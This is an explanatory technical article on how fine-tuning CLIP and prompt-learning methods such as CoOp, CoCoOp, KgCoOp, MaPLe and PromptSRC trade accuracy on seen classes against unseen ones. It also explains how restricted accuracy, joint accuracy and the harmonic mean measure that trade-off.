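# Accuracy on seen and unseen classes when fine-tuning CLIP and similar vision-language models

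## Zero-shot classification, label sets and the two ways of counting accuracy

CLIP is an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021. It can sort photographs into any list of classes a user writes in words, even if it has never trained on labelled photographs of those classes, which is called zero-shot classification. Zero-shot accuracy on specialised tasks is often mediocre, so users fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled images from their own task. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on the classes in those images but often lowers it on other classes, which makes CLIP less flexible. The size of this drop depends on the training method, the datasets and how one counts a correct answer.

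### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 terms, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per term.

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so CLIP can compare a picture directly with a sentence. It does this using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is highest when they point in the same direction.

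Training uses batches of N image-text pairs. Each batch has N × N possible pairings of an image with a text, of which only N are real. Each training step adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lower that of the other N² − N. The loss is a cross-entropy computed in both directions, from each image to its text and from each text to its image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, and they observe that each step therefore resembles a made-up classification task with 32,768 classes, each with one example and a sentence in place of a class number.

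CLIP's developers first tried training a model to write each image's caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained. Training the simpler model to match images with captions instead made it another four times more efficient.

### Building a classifier out of words

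Suppose that a user wants to sort pictures of pets by breed. The user writes one sentence for each breed, such as "a photo of a beagle", and the text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding w(c), where c stands for the class. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding x. For every class, CLIP takes the cosine similarity of x and w(c) and divides it by a temperature τ, a number that it learned in pretraining. The result is the class's logit, its raw score:

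s(c) = cos(x, w(c)) / τ

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(y | x) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(c))

The sum runs over every class c in the label set, which is the list of class names the classifier chooses from. CLIP assigns the image to the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Dividing by τ magnifies small differences in cosine similarity. Radford and colleagues capped the magnification at a factor of 100. At that value, cosine similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 become logits of 26 and 25, which makes the first class 2.7 times as probable as the second.

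The wording of the sentence affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet contains both the crane that flies and the crane on a building site, and "boxer" may be a dog or an athlete. The template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare names, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50 image network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet training images that ResNet-50 learned from.

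This calculation depends on the classes only through the vectors w(c). A user can add a class by passing one more sentence through the text encoder and storing the resulting vector, or remove a class by deleting its vector. Neither step needs an image or any training, so the same model can work with different label sets, such as one of pets and one of aircraft.

A conventional image classifier lacks this property, although its last layer also holds one weight vector per class. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the fact that each vector starts out random and is learned from training images of its class. The class name plays no part, so a class without images has no usable vector. Two large image models that preceded CLIP were trained on huge collections of images with hashtags or noisy labels, but their classifiers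 were limited to 1,000 and 18,291 classes respectively.

Fine-tuning CLIP in the usual way, by attaching a new trainable layer to the image encoder, brings back the same limit. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue that this discards what the text encoder has learned about language and fits the classifier only to the training classes. Their method, *CLIPood*, keeps the text embeddings as the classifier and trains only the image encoder. Prompt learning leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a few input vectors that replace the words around the class name, such as "a photo of a".

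Adding names to the label set requires no extra training, but it lowers accuracy. Each name adds a term to the sum in the softmax and another class to which an image can be wrongly assigned.

### Seen and unseen classes

Fine-tuning data rarely cover every class that a user will later need. Seen classes have labelled images in the fine-tuning data, while unseen classes are in the test label set but have no fine-tuning images. Papers on prompt learning usually call the two groups "base" and "new" classes, and other papers call them "fine-tuning" and "absent" classes.

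"Unseen" refers only to the fine-tuning data. CLIP's 400 million pretraining pairs may well contain pictures of an unseen class along with its name. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, stress that their unseen classes occurred in pretraining, and Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Transfer*, assume that the pretrained model already covers every test class. In that case, a drop in accuracy on unseen classes means that the model has lost an ability it had before fine-tuning.

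Older research on zero-shot learning used "zero-shot" more strictly but did not always meet that standard. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, checked the standard benchmarks of the time, in which methods used image features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In one collection of animal photographs, six of the ten supposedly unseen classes, including the chimpanzee and the giant panda, were among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In another benchmark, seven of the twelve unseen classes were. Every method scored higher on the overlapping classes than on the rest. When Xian and colleagues chose new test classes without overlap, the accuracy of one leading method on the animal photographs fell from 78.6% to 59.9%, although some of that fall may reflect harder classes. Seen and unseen classes cannot be separated this cleanly for a model trained on much of the public web,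 so the CLIP literature uses the weaker meaning.

### Adapting to new images and keeping what pretraining gave

On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tested, zero-shot CLIP was 10 to 25 percentage points less accurate than a linear classifier trained on the same image features with the full training data. It did poorly on satellite photographs, tumours in lymph-node tissue, German traffic signs and counting objects. Fine-tuning on labelled images from such a task teaches the model what the pictures look like and which fine distinctions between classes matter.

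There are equally good reasons to preserve the pretrained model. Tu and colleagues give the example of a camera trap that photographs wildlife at a new site. Its early pictures can teach a model the site's lighting and background, but a rare or migrating species that the model must later recognise may not appear during the weeks when the owner collects training data. They also describe a biologist who fine-tunes a classifier on some harmless plants and uses it in the field, where it will probably label similar-looking toxic plants as harmless.

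The training loss accounts for only one of these aims. No training image comes from an unseen class, so the loss never penalises mistakes on images from those classes. Including the unseen class names in the label set during training makes the effect worse, because those names are wrong answers for every training image, so training only pushes their scores down. Tu and colleagues conclude that a model trained this way will rarely predict an unseen class for any input.

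Shu and colleagues freeze the text encoder because they see a further risk in training it. A fine-tuning set may contain many varied images, but its text consists of a few dozen or a few hundred class names, and an encoder trained on so little text can lose the relations between concepts that it learned from millions of captions.

Radford and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a handful of labelled images per class and tried adding a penalty that kept the new weights near the zero-shot ones. But tuning the penalty strength often led to a value so large that the result was just the zero-shot classifier.

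### Restricted and joint accuracy

A test of a fine-tuned model on unseen classes can let the model choose only among those classes or among all classes, seen and unseen. The two methods can give very different accuracies.

Mai and colleagues use a notation that covers both. Let S be the set of seen classes, U the set of unseen classes, and Y all of them together. For any two sets of classes A and B,

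Acc(A/B) = (images from classes in A whose highest-scoring class in B is the correct one) / (all images from classes in A)

Restricted accuracy, written Acc(S/S) for the seen classes and Acc(U/U) for the unseen ones, is measured when the model can assign an image only to classes in the image's own group. Joint accuracy, written Acc(S/Y) and Acc(U/Y), is measured when the model can assign every image to any class. For the same model and images, joint accuracy cannot exceed restricted accuracy, because a class with the highest logit among all classes also has the highest logit within its own group, while the reverse need not hold.

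An example with invented numbers shows how the two come apart. Suppose that someone has fine-tuned CLIP on labelled pictures of Abyssinian cats, beagles and pugs. Bengal, Birman and Sphynx cats are unseen. The model now receives a picture of a Bengal cat and produces these logits:

| Class | Group | Logit | Probability among unseen classes | Probability among all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal (correct) | unseen | 26.0 | 81% | 25% |
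| Birman | unseen | 24.5 | 18% | 6% |
| Sphynx | unseen | 22.0 | 1% | under 1% |
| Abyssinian | seen | 27.0 | not an option | 69% |
| Beagle | seen | 19.0 | not an option | under 1% |
| Pug | seen | 18.0 | not an option | under 1% |

The model classifies the picture correctly, by a comfortable margin, when the label set contains only the unseen breeds, but it answers "Abyssinian" when the set contains all six. The picture therefore counts as correct in Acc(U/U) and incorrect in Acc(U/Y), although the logits are the same. The model distinguishes the unseen breeds well enough, but its score for one seen breed is too high. If the Abyssinian logit had been just under 26, both answers would have been correct.

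Accuracy on unseen classes can fall enormously when the label set also includes the seen classes. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) measured this before CLIP, on methods that learned from seen classes and recognized unseen ones through descriptions of their attributes. On a dataset of 40 seen and 10 unseen animal classes, one method scored 73.4% on the unseen animals when it chose among only those ten classes, and 0.4% when it chose among all fifty. Its accuracy on seen animals was 81.0% whether it chose among the 40 seen classes or all fifty. The methods had never trained on images of unseen classes as counterexamples, so the seen classes scored higher and nearly every unseen animal received a seen label.

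Zero-shot CLIP shows a much smaller gap between restricted and full-label-set accuracy, since fine-tuning has not yet favored any classes. Zhou and colleagues split the classes of each of eleven datasets in half and tested zero-shot CLIP on them. Its restricted accuracy averaged 69.34% on one half and 74.22% on the other, and its accuracy over both halves with the full label set was 65.22%. This drop comes from having twice as many class names to confuse. A larger drop in a fine-tuned model points to logit bias, the tendency to score seen classes too high relative to unseen ones.

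The appropriate count depends on the use. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenworldAUC*, criticise restricted accuracy because it requires test images to be sorted into seen and unseen classes beforehand, which cannot be relied on in deployment. For a camera trap or a field guide to plants, that criticism is decisive. Restricted accuracy does suit a user who fine-tunes on one list of classes and then replaces it with an entirely different one. It also helps diagnose errors, because it separates confusion among the unseen classes from confusion between seen and unseen classes.

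A single joint accuracy over all test images depends on the proportion of images from seen classes, because it averages Acc(S/Y) and Acc(U/Y), weighted by the number of images in each group. A model with 90% accuracy on images of seen classes and 30% on images of unseen classes scores 60% if the test set is split evenly and 84% if nine images in ten are of seen classes. Chao and colleagues therefore reported the two accuracies separately and summarised them by the area under a curve that traces the trade-off. Hua and colleagues later designed OpenworldAUC, which does not depend on that proportion.

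### The harmonic mean

Most papers on prompt learning rank methods by the harmonic mean, HM, of seen accuracy a and unseen accuracy b:

HM = 2ab / (a + b)

Xian and colleagues introduced the harmonic mean to zero-shot benchmarks because, in an ordinary average, very high accuracy on seen classes can hide poor accuracy on unseen ones. A model with 90% accuracy on seen classes and 30% on unseen classes has the same ordinary average as a model with 60% on both, but its harmonic mean is 45% instead of 60%.

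The harmonic mean can be computed from either joint or restricted accuracies, and usage has shifted. Xian and colleagues used joint accuracies, with seen and unseen classes in one label set, and averaged them class by class so that a class with few images counted as much as a common one. Zhou and colleagues, and most CLIP papers after them, use restricted accuracies. The harmonic mean of restricted accuracies doesn't measure confusion between seen and unseen classes. Hua and colleagues prove that for any model, one can construct another that has the same harmonic mean but mistakes more images of seen classes for unseen ones.

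The order of averaging can also matter. Zhou and colleagues averaged accuracy over their eleven datasets and then took the harmonic mean, which gives 71.70 for zero-shot CLIP and 71.66 for CoOp, the earliest prompt-learning method for CLIP. Taking the harmonic mean on each dataset first and then averaging the eleven results gives 71.6 for CLIP and 70.8 for CoOp. Differences of less than a point between methods deserve little weight unless the scores were calculated the same way.

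### Two test suites

Much of the evidence on seen and unseen classes comes from two collections of datasets. The older is the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, or VTAB, which Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, built at Google to test how well a pretrained model adapts to a new task from few examples, normally 1,000 labelled images per task. It has 19 tasks:

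- Seven use ordinary photographs: Caltech101 and CIFAR-100 (objects), DTD (textures), Flowers102, Pets, SUN397 (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers).
- Four use images from specialist equipment: Resisc45 and EuroSAT (views of the earth from above), Patch Camelyon (tumour tissue) and Diabetic Retinopathy (scans of the eye).
- Eight concern the structure of a scene: counting objects and judging their distance in Clevr, location and orientation in dSprites, the angle of the object and of the camera in SmallNORB, the distance to a vehicle in KITTI, and the time needed to reach an object in the DMLab maze.

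Zhai and colleagues converted every VTAB task into classification, so that a distance, for example, becomes one of several ranges. Such classes are numbers or intervals without natural names, so they give CLIP's text encoder little useful information. Tu and colleagues and Mai and colleagues therefore used only the eight VTAB datasets that come with text labels. The original VTAB supplies training images for all classes, but both groups fine-tuned CLIP on about half the classes of each dataset and reported joint accuracy on all of them. On Caltech101, they trained on 50 classes and tested on all 101.

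VTAB forbids pretraining on any of its images. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, count this among its advantages, since benchmarks for large pretrained models do not generally guarantee that a model hasn't been pretrained on their images. The rule does not stop a model from learning the same classes from other images.

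The other collection is the eleven-dataset suite that Zhou and colleagues used for prompt learning. It includes ImageNet and Caltech101 for general objects, OxfordPets, StanfordCars, Flowers102, Food101 and FGVCAircraft for fine distinctions within one category, SUN397 for scenes, UCF101 for human actions, DTD for textures and EuroSAT for satellite images. Six of the eleven also belong to VTAB, so different images can explain only part of any disagreement between results on the two suites. Experimenters split each dataset's classes into two halves, train on 16 images per class from one half, and then measure restricted accuracy on each half. The training sets range from 80 images for EuroSAT's five seen classes to 8,000 for ImageNet's 500, but every dataset counts equally in the final average. This protocol is still standard. *PPOM* (2026), a technique that improves finished prompt-learning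 models without further training, reports accuracy on both halves and their harmonic mean.

The halves are not equally difficult. Zero-shot CLIP scores 27.19% on the seen half of FGVCAircraft and 36.29% on the unseen half. A fine-tuned model's accuracy on unseen classes is therefore best compared with zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on the same classes. Zhou and colleagues point out that this baseline has a small advantage, because CLIP's developers tuned its hand-written prompt for each dataset knowing all the test classes, including those that a prompt-learning method never sees in training.

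## CoOp and CoCoOp: prompts trained on half the classes

In 2022, the drop on unseen classes appeared even in CoOp, a prompt-learning method that leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. CoOp's developers designed a second method, CoCoOp, to fix it.

### How CoOp trains a prompt

Writing good prompts by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, found that adding the word "a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy on Caltech101 by more than five percentage points. Their method, Context Optimization (CoOp), finds the prompt by training.

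CLIP's text encoder first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a word embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. CoOp replaces the embeddings of "a photo of a" with M context vectors, v₁ to v_M, whose values training can set freely. It then repeats these steps:

1. CoOp places the context vectors in front of the word embedding of each seen class's name, giving t(c) = [v₁, ..., v_M, name of c]. All classes share the same context vectors.
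2. The frozen text encoder g turns each sequence into a class embedding, w(c) = g(t(c)).
3. The frozen image encoder turns a training image into an embedding x. The model computes a probability for each class from the cosine similarities, as in zero-shot classification, but only seen classes appear in the sum.
4. The cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), is small when the correct class y has a high probability.
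5. The gradient, which gives the direction of change that lowers the loss fastest, passes back through the text encoder to the context vectors. The optimiser moves them a small step in that direction and changes nothing else.

With four context vectors, CoOp learns 4 × 512 = 2,048 parameters, while CLIP has about 150 million. After training, the user passes each class name through the text encoder once, with the learned vectors in front, and stores the results. This works for any name, including the name of an unseen class. A second version of CoOp learns separate context vectors for every class, which helps on some fine-grained datasets, but it has no vectors for a class without training images.

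The learned prompts are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to each vector and found a few that suited the task, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, among many that made no sense.

With a ResNet-50 image encoder and 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over eleven datasets, and by more than 45 on EuroSAT's satellite images. On ImageNet, also with 16 images per class, CoOp raised accuracy from 58.18% to 62.95%, while training the whole image encoder lowered it to 18.28%. The learned prompts also held up well on sketches, paintings and other unusual pictures of ImageNet classes. But every class in these tests had training images, so the tests could not show whether accuracy fell on unseen classes.

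### The test on the other half

The same group supplied the missing test, the half-and-half split with restricted accuracy on each half, in the 2022 paper that introduced CoCoOp. Zhou and colleagues used the CLIP version with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, a transformer that processes a picture in patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Four context vectors started at the embeddings of "a photo of a", and each result is an average of three training runs. These are the averages over the eleven datasets:

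| Method | Seen | Unseen | Harmonic mean | All classes in one label set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 | 65.22 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 | 65.55 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 | 69.13 |

CoOp gained 13.35 points on seen classes and lost 11.00 on unseen ones. Its unseen accuracy was below that of zero-shot CLIP on all eleven datasets. Yet the harmonic mean hardly distinguishes the two models:

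CLIP: 2 × 69.34 × 74.22 / (69.34 + 74.22) = 71.70

CoOp: 2 × 82.69 × 63.22 / (82.69 + 63.22) = 71.66

The harmonic mean can also be written as HM = m − d²/m, where m is the ordinary average of the two accuracies and d is half the gap between them. For CLIP, m is 71.78 and the gap subtracts 0.08 points. For CoOp, m is 72.96 and the gap subtracts 1.30. CoOp's larger gap almost exactly cancels its higher average, so the two harmonic means are nearly equal.

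CoOp is clearly the better choice for someone who needs only the seen classes, and the hand-written prompt is better for someone who needs only the unseen ones. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies is useful for ranking methods that aim at both groups, but readers need both accuracies to know which classes a model handles well.

CoOp also barely improved on zero-shot CLIP in joint accuracy (last column), despite training on labelled images. Because this figure pools seen and unseen classes, we cannot tell from it whether CoOp's errors come from favouring seen classes or from confusing unseen classes with one another.

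### Why unseen classes suffer when the encoders stay frozen

The text encoder computes each class embedding from its whole input sequence, including the context vectors. Changing the shared vectors therefore changes the embedding of every class, including classes not seen in training.

*Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* (2023) reports an experiment that gave CLIP random context vectors and changed nothing else. Over 100 random draws, accuracy averaged 59.65% on Caltech101 and only 14.86% on Flowers102. Hand-written prompts score around 70% or higher on each half of Flowers102, although choosing among half the names is easier. The random prompts still scored far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing, so the class name carries a good deal of information by itself, but the context strongly affects how well the encoder uses it.

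Small shifts can also change the prediction. If two unseen classes have cosine similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 to an image and a new prompt lowers only the first, by 0.02, the prediction switches to the second class.

The training loss does not prevent such errors, because it is low for any prompt that separates the seen classes, regardless of where that prompt places the unseen ones. Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, argue that cross-entropy alone tends to widen the angles between class embeddings, which discards the finer similarities between related classes that CLIP learned in pretraining.

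Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, compared CoOp's class embeddings with those from hand-written prompts on eleven datasets. Unseen accuracy fell by a larger proportion on datasets where the two were farther apart. The texture dataset DTD had both the greatest distance and the greatest relative drop, 20.63%. This is only a correlation, and the datasets differ in other ways, but it fits the mechanism. The starting point seems to matter for a similar reason. In the 2021 tests, where all classes had training images, random starting vectors and "a photo of a" both averaged 72.65%. In the 2022 tests with unseen classes, starting from the words was better for both seen and unseen classes.

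CoOp also loses more unseen accuracy the longer it trains. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, found that on Caltech101 its unseen accuracy fell throughout training. Accuracy on test images of seen classes rose for about ten epochs, or passes through the training images, and then declined too. Accuracy on the training images kept improving, so it did not reveal either decline. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of Vision-Language Model Finetuning for OOD Generalization* (2024) later showed that with a long training schedule, CoOp's unseen accuracy declined on every dataset considered.

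Ma and colleagues saved the prompt after every epoch to see how it changed during training. On the four datasets they compared, the prompt's main direction of movement in epochs 1 to 10 was almost at right angles to its main direction in epochs 31 to 50. They then retrained from the same start, letting the prompt move only along the early directions. With a ResNet-50 encoder and four images per class, this raised average unseen accuracy from 58.75% to 62.30% without lowering seen accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP scored 69.05% on the same unseen classes, so late movement accounts for only part of the loss.

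### CoCoOp makes a prompt for each image

Zhou and colleagues blamed CoOp's failure on its prompt, which is fixed after training and so suits only the classes it was trained on. Conditional Context Optimization (CoCoOp) adjusts the prompt to each image.

It adds a small neural network, the Meta-Net, which has two layers with a narrow middle one-sixteenth as wide as the input. The Meta-Net takes the image embedding x and outputs a single vector π = h(x) with the length of a word embedding. CoCoOp adds π to every context vector:

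v_m(x) = v_m + π, for m = 1, ..., M

The prompt for class c becomes t(c, x) = [v₁(x), ..., v_M(x), name of c], and the text encoder turns it into a class embedding specific to image x. Training updates the context vectors and the Meta-Net together, again with cross-entropy on the seen classes.

CoCoOp recovered most of the accuracy that CoOp had lost on unseen classes, averaging 71.69% against CoOp's 63.22%, but it scored 2.22 points lower than CoOp on seen classes. Its unseen accuracy was still 2.53 points below zero-shot CLIP's on average, and lower on seven of the eleven datasets. Zhou and colleagues also learned prompts from all 1,000 ImageNet classes and applied them unchanged to the other ten datasets. CoCoOp's advantage over CoOp was much smaller there, with an average of 65.74% against 63.88%.

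CoCoOp is slower than CoOp. CoOp runs the text encoder once per class and reuses the stored embeddings for every image. CoCoOp runs the encoder again for each image, with one prompt per class, so a single image needs 1,000 prompts on ImageNet. *Patch-Prompt Aligned Bayesian Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that CoOp processes 645 images per second on Food101 and CoCoOp 37. Training is also slower, at 160 milliseconds per image for CoCoOp and 6 for CoOp, according to Yao and colleagues. CoCoOp needs so much memory that its developers trained it on one image at a time, for ten epochs.

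### Does the image explain the gain?

Zhou and colleagues argue that conditioning the prompt on the image shifts the focus from a particular set of classes to each image, and hence to the whole task. They compare this to captioning, where the text has to describe the given image.

The CoCoOp paper ruled out the explanation that CoCoOp does better on unseen classes simply because it has more trainable parameters. Enlarging CoOp to 60 context vectors on ImageNet gave it 30,720 parameters, close to CoCoOp's 34,816, but its accuracy on unseen classes fell from 67.88% to 65.34%, while CoCoOp reached 70.43%. *MaPLe* (2022) also tested a CoCoOp with a larger Meta-Net as a control. It scored 80.14% on seen and 72.02% on unseen classes, almost the same as the original.

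Neither control tests whether the image matters. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* by feeding the Meta-Net one fixed vector of random noise instead of the image embedding. Averaged over the eleven datasets, the noise version was more accurate than the original CoCoOp on both seen and unseen classes.

This is strong evidence against the published explanation. With a constant input, the Meta-Net's output is also constant, so the finished prompt is the same for every image and CoOp could in principle have learned it. Any advantage the noise version has over CoOp must come from the path training takes.

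Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from information about the class. When the Meta-Net received CLIP's text embedding of the class name, accuracy on both seen and unseen classes came close to that of a variant that used each class's average image embedding. A real user would not have these averages for unseen classes. Their own method adds a similar class-dependent adjustment to CoOp, along with a modified loss, and raises CoOp's accuracy on unseen classes from 69.68% to 73.92%.

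The training schedule may account for much of the original gap. CoOp's score on unseen classes varies widely between papers that all use ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class:

| Run | Seen | Unseen | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, Zhou and colleagues | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoOp, Yao and colleagues | 82.63 | 67.99 | 74.60 |
| CoOp for 10 epochs, Zhang and colleagues | 80.82 | 69.68 | 74.84 |
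| CoCoOp for 10 epochs, Zhou and colleagues | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |

When CoOp also trains for ten epochs, CoCoOp's lead on unseen classes shrinks from 8.47 points to 2.01, and CoOp is slightly ahead on seen classes. The comparison is imperfect because the two runs come from different papers and CoCoOp, with one image per batch, updates its prompt more often in each epoch. Still, CoOp closes most of the published gap without conditioning its prompt on the image. Ma and colleagues also found little benefit from conditioning when they used ResNet-50, four images per class and 16 randomly initialised context vectors. In their tests, CoCoOp scored 60.42% on unseen classes, only 1.67 points above CoOp and far below zero-shot CLIP.

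### Later scores

Both methods now serve mainly as baselines. *MERGETUNE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists results on the same eleven datasets with the same encoder. PromptSRC, a 2023 method that penalises departures from the pretrained model, scores 84.26% on seen classes and 76.10% on unseen classes, higher than CoOp and zero-shot CLIP on both. PromptKD, which learns from a teacher model, reaches 86.96% and 80.73%. *ProCAP* (2026) reports 85.43% and 77.61%. The best published harmonic means are 82.7 without extra data and 84.4 with it, according to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

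CoOp also reduces accuracy on unseen classes when it is applied to a stronger pretrained model. The same 2026 paper tests CoOp on PE-Core, a newer image-text model whose zero-shot accuracy on the unseen halves is 85.8%. Training a CoOp prompt on the seen halves lowered that accuracy to 81.3%.

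## KgCoOp, MaPLe and PromptSRC: holding prompts close to the pretrained model

CoOp's accuracy on unseen classes drops most on datasets where its class embeddings move furthest from those of hand-written prompts. The main remedy in 2023 and 2024 was to penalize that movement during training. Prompts trained this way keep most of CoOp's gain on seen classes and come close to zero-shot CLIP on unseen classes, sometimes slightly exceeding it.

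### KgCoOp adds a distance to the loss

Yao and colleagues call their method Knowledge-guided Context Optimization, or KgCoOp. It trains the same shared context vectors as CoOp, with one extra term in the loss:

L = L_ce + λ · L_kg

L_kg = (1/N) Σ ‖w(c) − w₀(c)‖²

L_ce is the usual cross-entropy on labelled images, and the sum runs over the N seen classes. For each class c, w(c) is the text embedding from the learned prompt and w₀(c) is the one from a hand-written prompt. The w₀(c) embeddings never change, so KgCoOp computes them once and trains as fast as CoOp.

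The penalty is computed only on the seen classes, but it also helps the unseen ones, because a shared prompt that barely changes the embeddings of seen class names usually has little effect on those of other names.

The penalty weight λ trades seen accuracy against unseen accuracy. At λ = 0 the method is CoOp. At a very large λ the learned embeddings would hardly differ from the hand-written ones, and the result would be the zero-shot classifier. Yao and colleagues tried values up to 10. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies rose from 75.38 at λ = 0 to 77.0 at λ = 8, then fell to 76.79 at λ = 10. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the mean squared distance between learned and hand-written embeddings shrank from 0.18 to 0.006, which for unit vectors means cosine similarities of 0.91 and 0.997. The best prompt therefore barely moves the class embeddings, but CLIP's temperature magnifies small shifts.

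With λ = 8, the penalty raised CoOp's unseen accuracy from 67.99% to 73.6% and lowered its seen accuracy from 82.63% to 80.73%. The same penalty raised CoCoOp's unseen accuracy to 74.75%, just above zero-shot CLIP, but lowered its seen accuracy by 2.5 points, so the harmonic mean rose by only 0.49 points.

Accuracy depends on which distance the loss penalises. When Yao and colleagues penalised distance between the context vectors and the word embeddings of the hand-written prompt, seen accuracy dropped to 78.84%, unseen accuracy reached only 70.67%, and the harmonic mean was slightly below CoOp's. Penalising differences between the predictions of the learned and hand-written prompts gave a harmonic mean of 76.22, and penalising distance between their class embeddings gave 77.0. A likely reason is that different context vectors can produce similar class embeddings, so limiting the vectors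 restricts training without protecting the class embeddings used for classification.

KgCoOp's 73.6% accuracy on unseen classes is still below zero-shot CLIP's 74.22%. KgCoOp beat zero-shot CLIP on seven of the eleven datasets but trailed it by 4.91 points on textures (DTD), 3.07 on Flowers102 and 2.74 on FGVCAircraft.

### MaPLe links prompts in both encoders

CoOp and KgCoOp leave every image embedding as it was and can only move the class embeddings. *MaPLe*, short for Multi-modal Prompt Learning, adapts both encoders. It has no penalty term and trains with cross-entropy alone:

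1. Two learned vectors join the word vectors at the input of each of the text encoder's first nine layers.
2. A trained linear layer converts them from 512 numbers to 768, the width of the image encoder.
3. The converted vectors join the image patches at the same layer of the image encoder.
4. After each of these layers, MaPLe discards what the layer made of the prompt vectors and inserts fresh ones for the next. The ninth set stays in place through the remaining layers.

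Because the image prompts are computed from the text prompts, gradients from both encoders reach the text prompts. Unlinked prompts in the two encoders averaged 82.15% accuracy on seen classes and 74.07% on unseen classes, while linked prompts averaged 82.28% and 75.14%. The linear layers raise the number of trainable parameters from about 31,000 to 3.55 million. Sharing one linear layer across all depths reduces this to 0.41 million, but kept only about a third of linking's gain in harmonic mean.

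MaPLe's training is also short, at five epochs against ten for CoCoOp. That by itself limits how far the prompts can move.

### PromptSRC penalises drift in features and predictions

*Self-regulating Prompts* (Khattak, Wasim and colleagues, 2023) introduces PromptSRC, which puts prompts in both encoders and adds a penalty. It uses four unlinked prompt vectors per layer in each encoder and trains for 20 epochs. With cross-entropy alone, this setup reached 84.21% on seen classes but only 71.79% on unseen ones. The unlinked prompts in the MaPLe experiments did better on unseen classes, at 74.07%, probably because their training schedule was shorter.

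The full loss compares the prompted model with a frozen copy of CLIP at every step:

L = L_ce + 10 · L_image + 25 · L_text + L_logits

L_image is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' embeddings of the same image, and L_text is the same sum for their embeddings of the class names. L_logits is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities, which measures how far one distribution is from the other and is zero when they match.

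PromptSRC has two further components. The first adds variety to the text side of the penalty, because each seen class has sixteen training images but only one name. Khattak and colleagues write each name into 60 different templates and average the frozen embeddings to get the target for L_text. The second component averages the prompts over the course of training, using weights that follow a bell curve and peak in the middle epochs. Early prompts get little weight because most of them start from random values, and the weights fall again for late prompts because these have specialised on the seen classes.

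| Version | Seen | Unseen | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in both encoders, cross-entropy only | 84.21 | 71.79 | 77.51 |
| With agreement penalty | 84.21 | 75.38 | 79.55 |
| With penalty and averaging over epochs | 84.16 | 75.69 | 79.70 |
| With penalty, averaging and 60 templates | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 |

PromptSRC's penalty supplies 3.59 of the 4.31 points gained on unseen classes without lowering accuracy on seen ones, whereas KgCoOp's penalty did lower seen accuracy. This may be because prompts in both encoders have enough freedom to fit the seen classes while staying near the frozen model, but Khattak and colleagues did not test this. Later work on merging models after fine-tuning reports that the classification loss and this kind of penalty do conflict.

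The choice of averaging again involves a tradeoff between accuracy on seen and unseen classes. Weighting every epoch equally gave 76.47% on unseen classes, better than bell-curve weighting, but only 83.50% on seen classes.

The benefit is smaller when the label set changes completely. When trained on ImageNet and tested on the other ten datasets, PromptSRC averaged 65.81% accuracy, barely above CoCoOp and below MaPLe's 66.30%.

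### DePT and the Base-New Tradeoff

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DePT*, named this problem the "Base-New Tradeoff", in which a tuned model that does better on seen classes does worse on unseen ones, and vice versa. They trace it to the embedding channels, the individual positions in an embedding's list of numbers. In their account, prompt tuning fills most channels with knowledge that serves only the seen classes, crowding out knowledge that both seen and unseen classes need.

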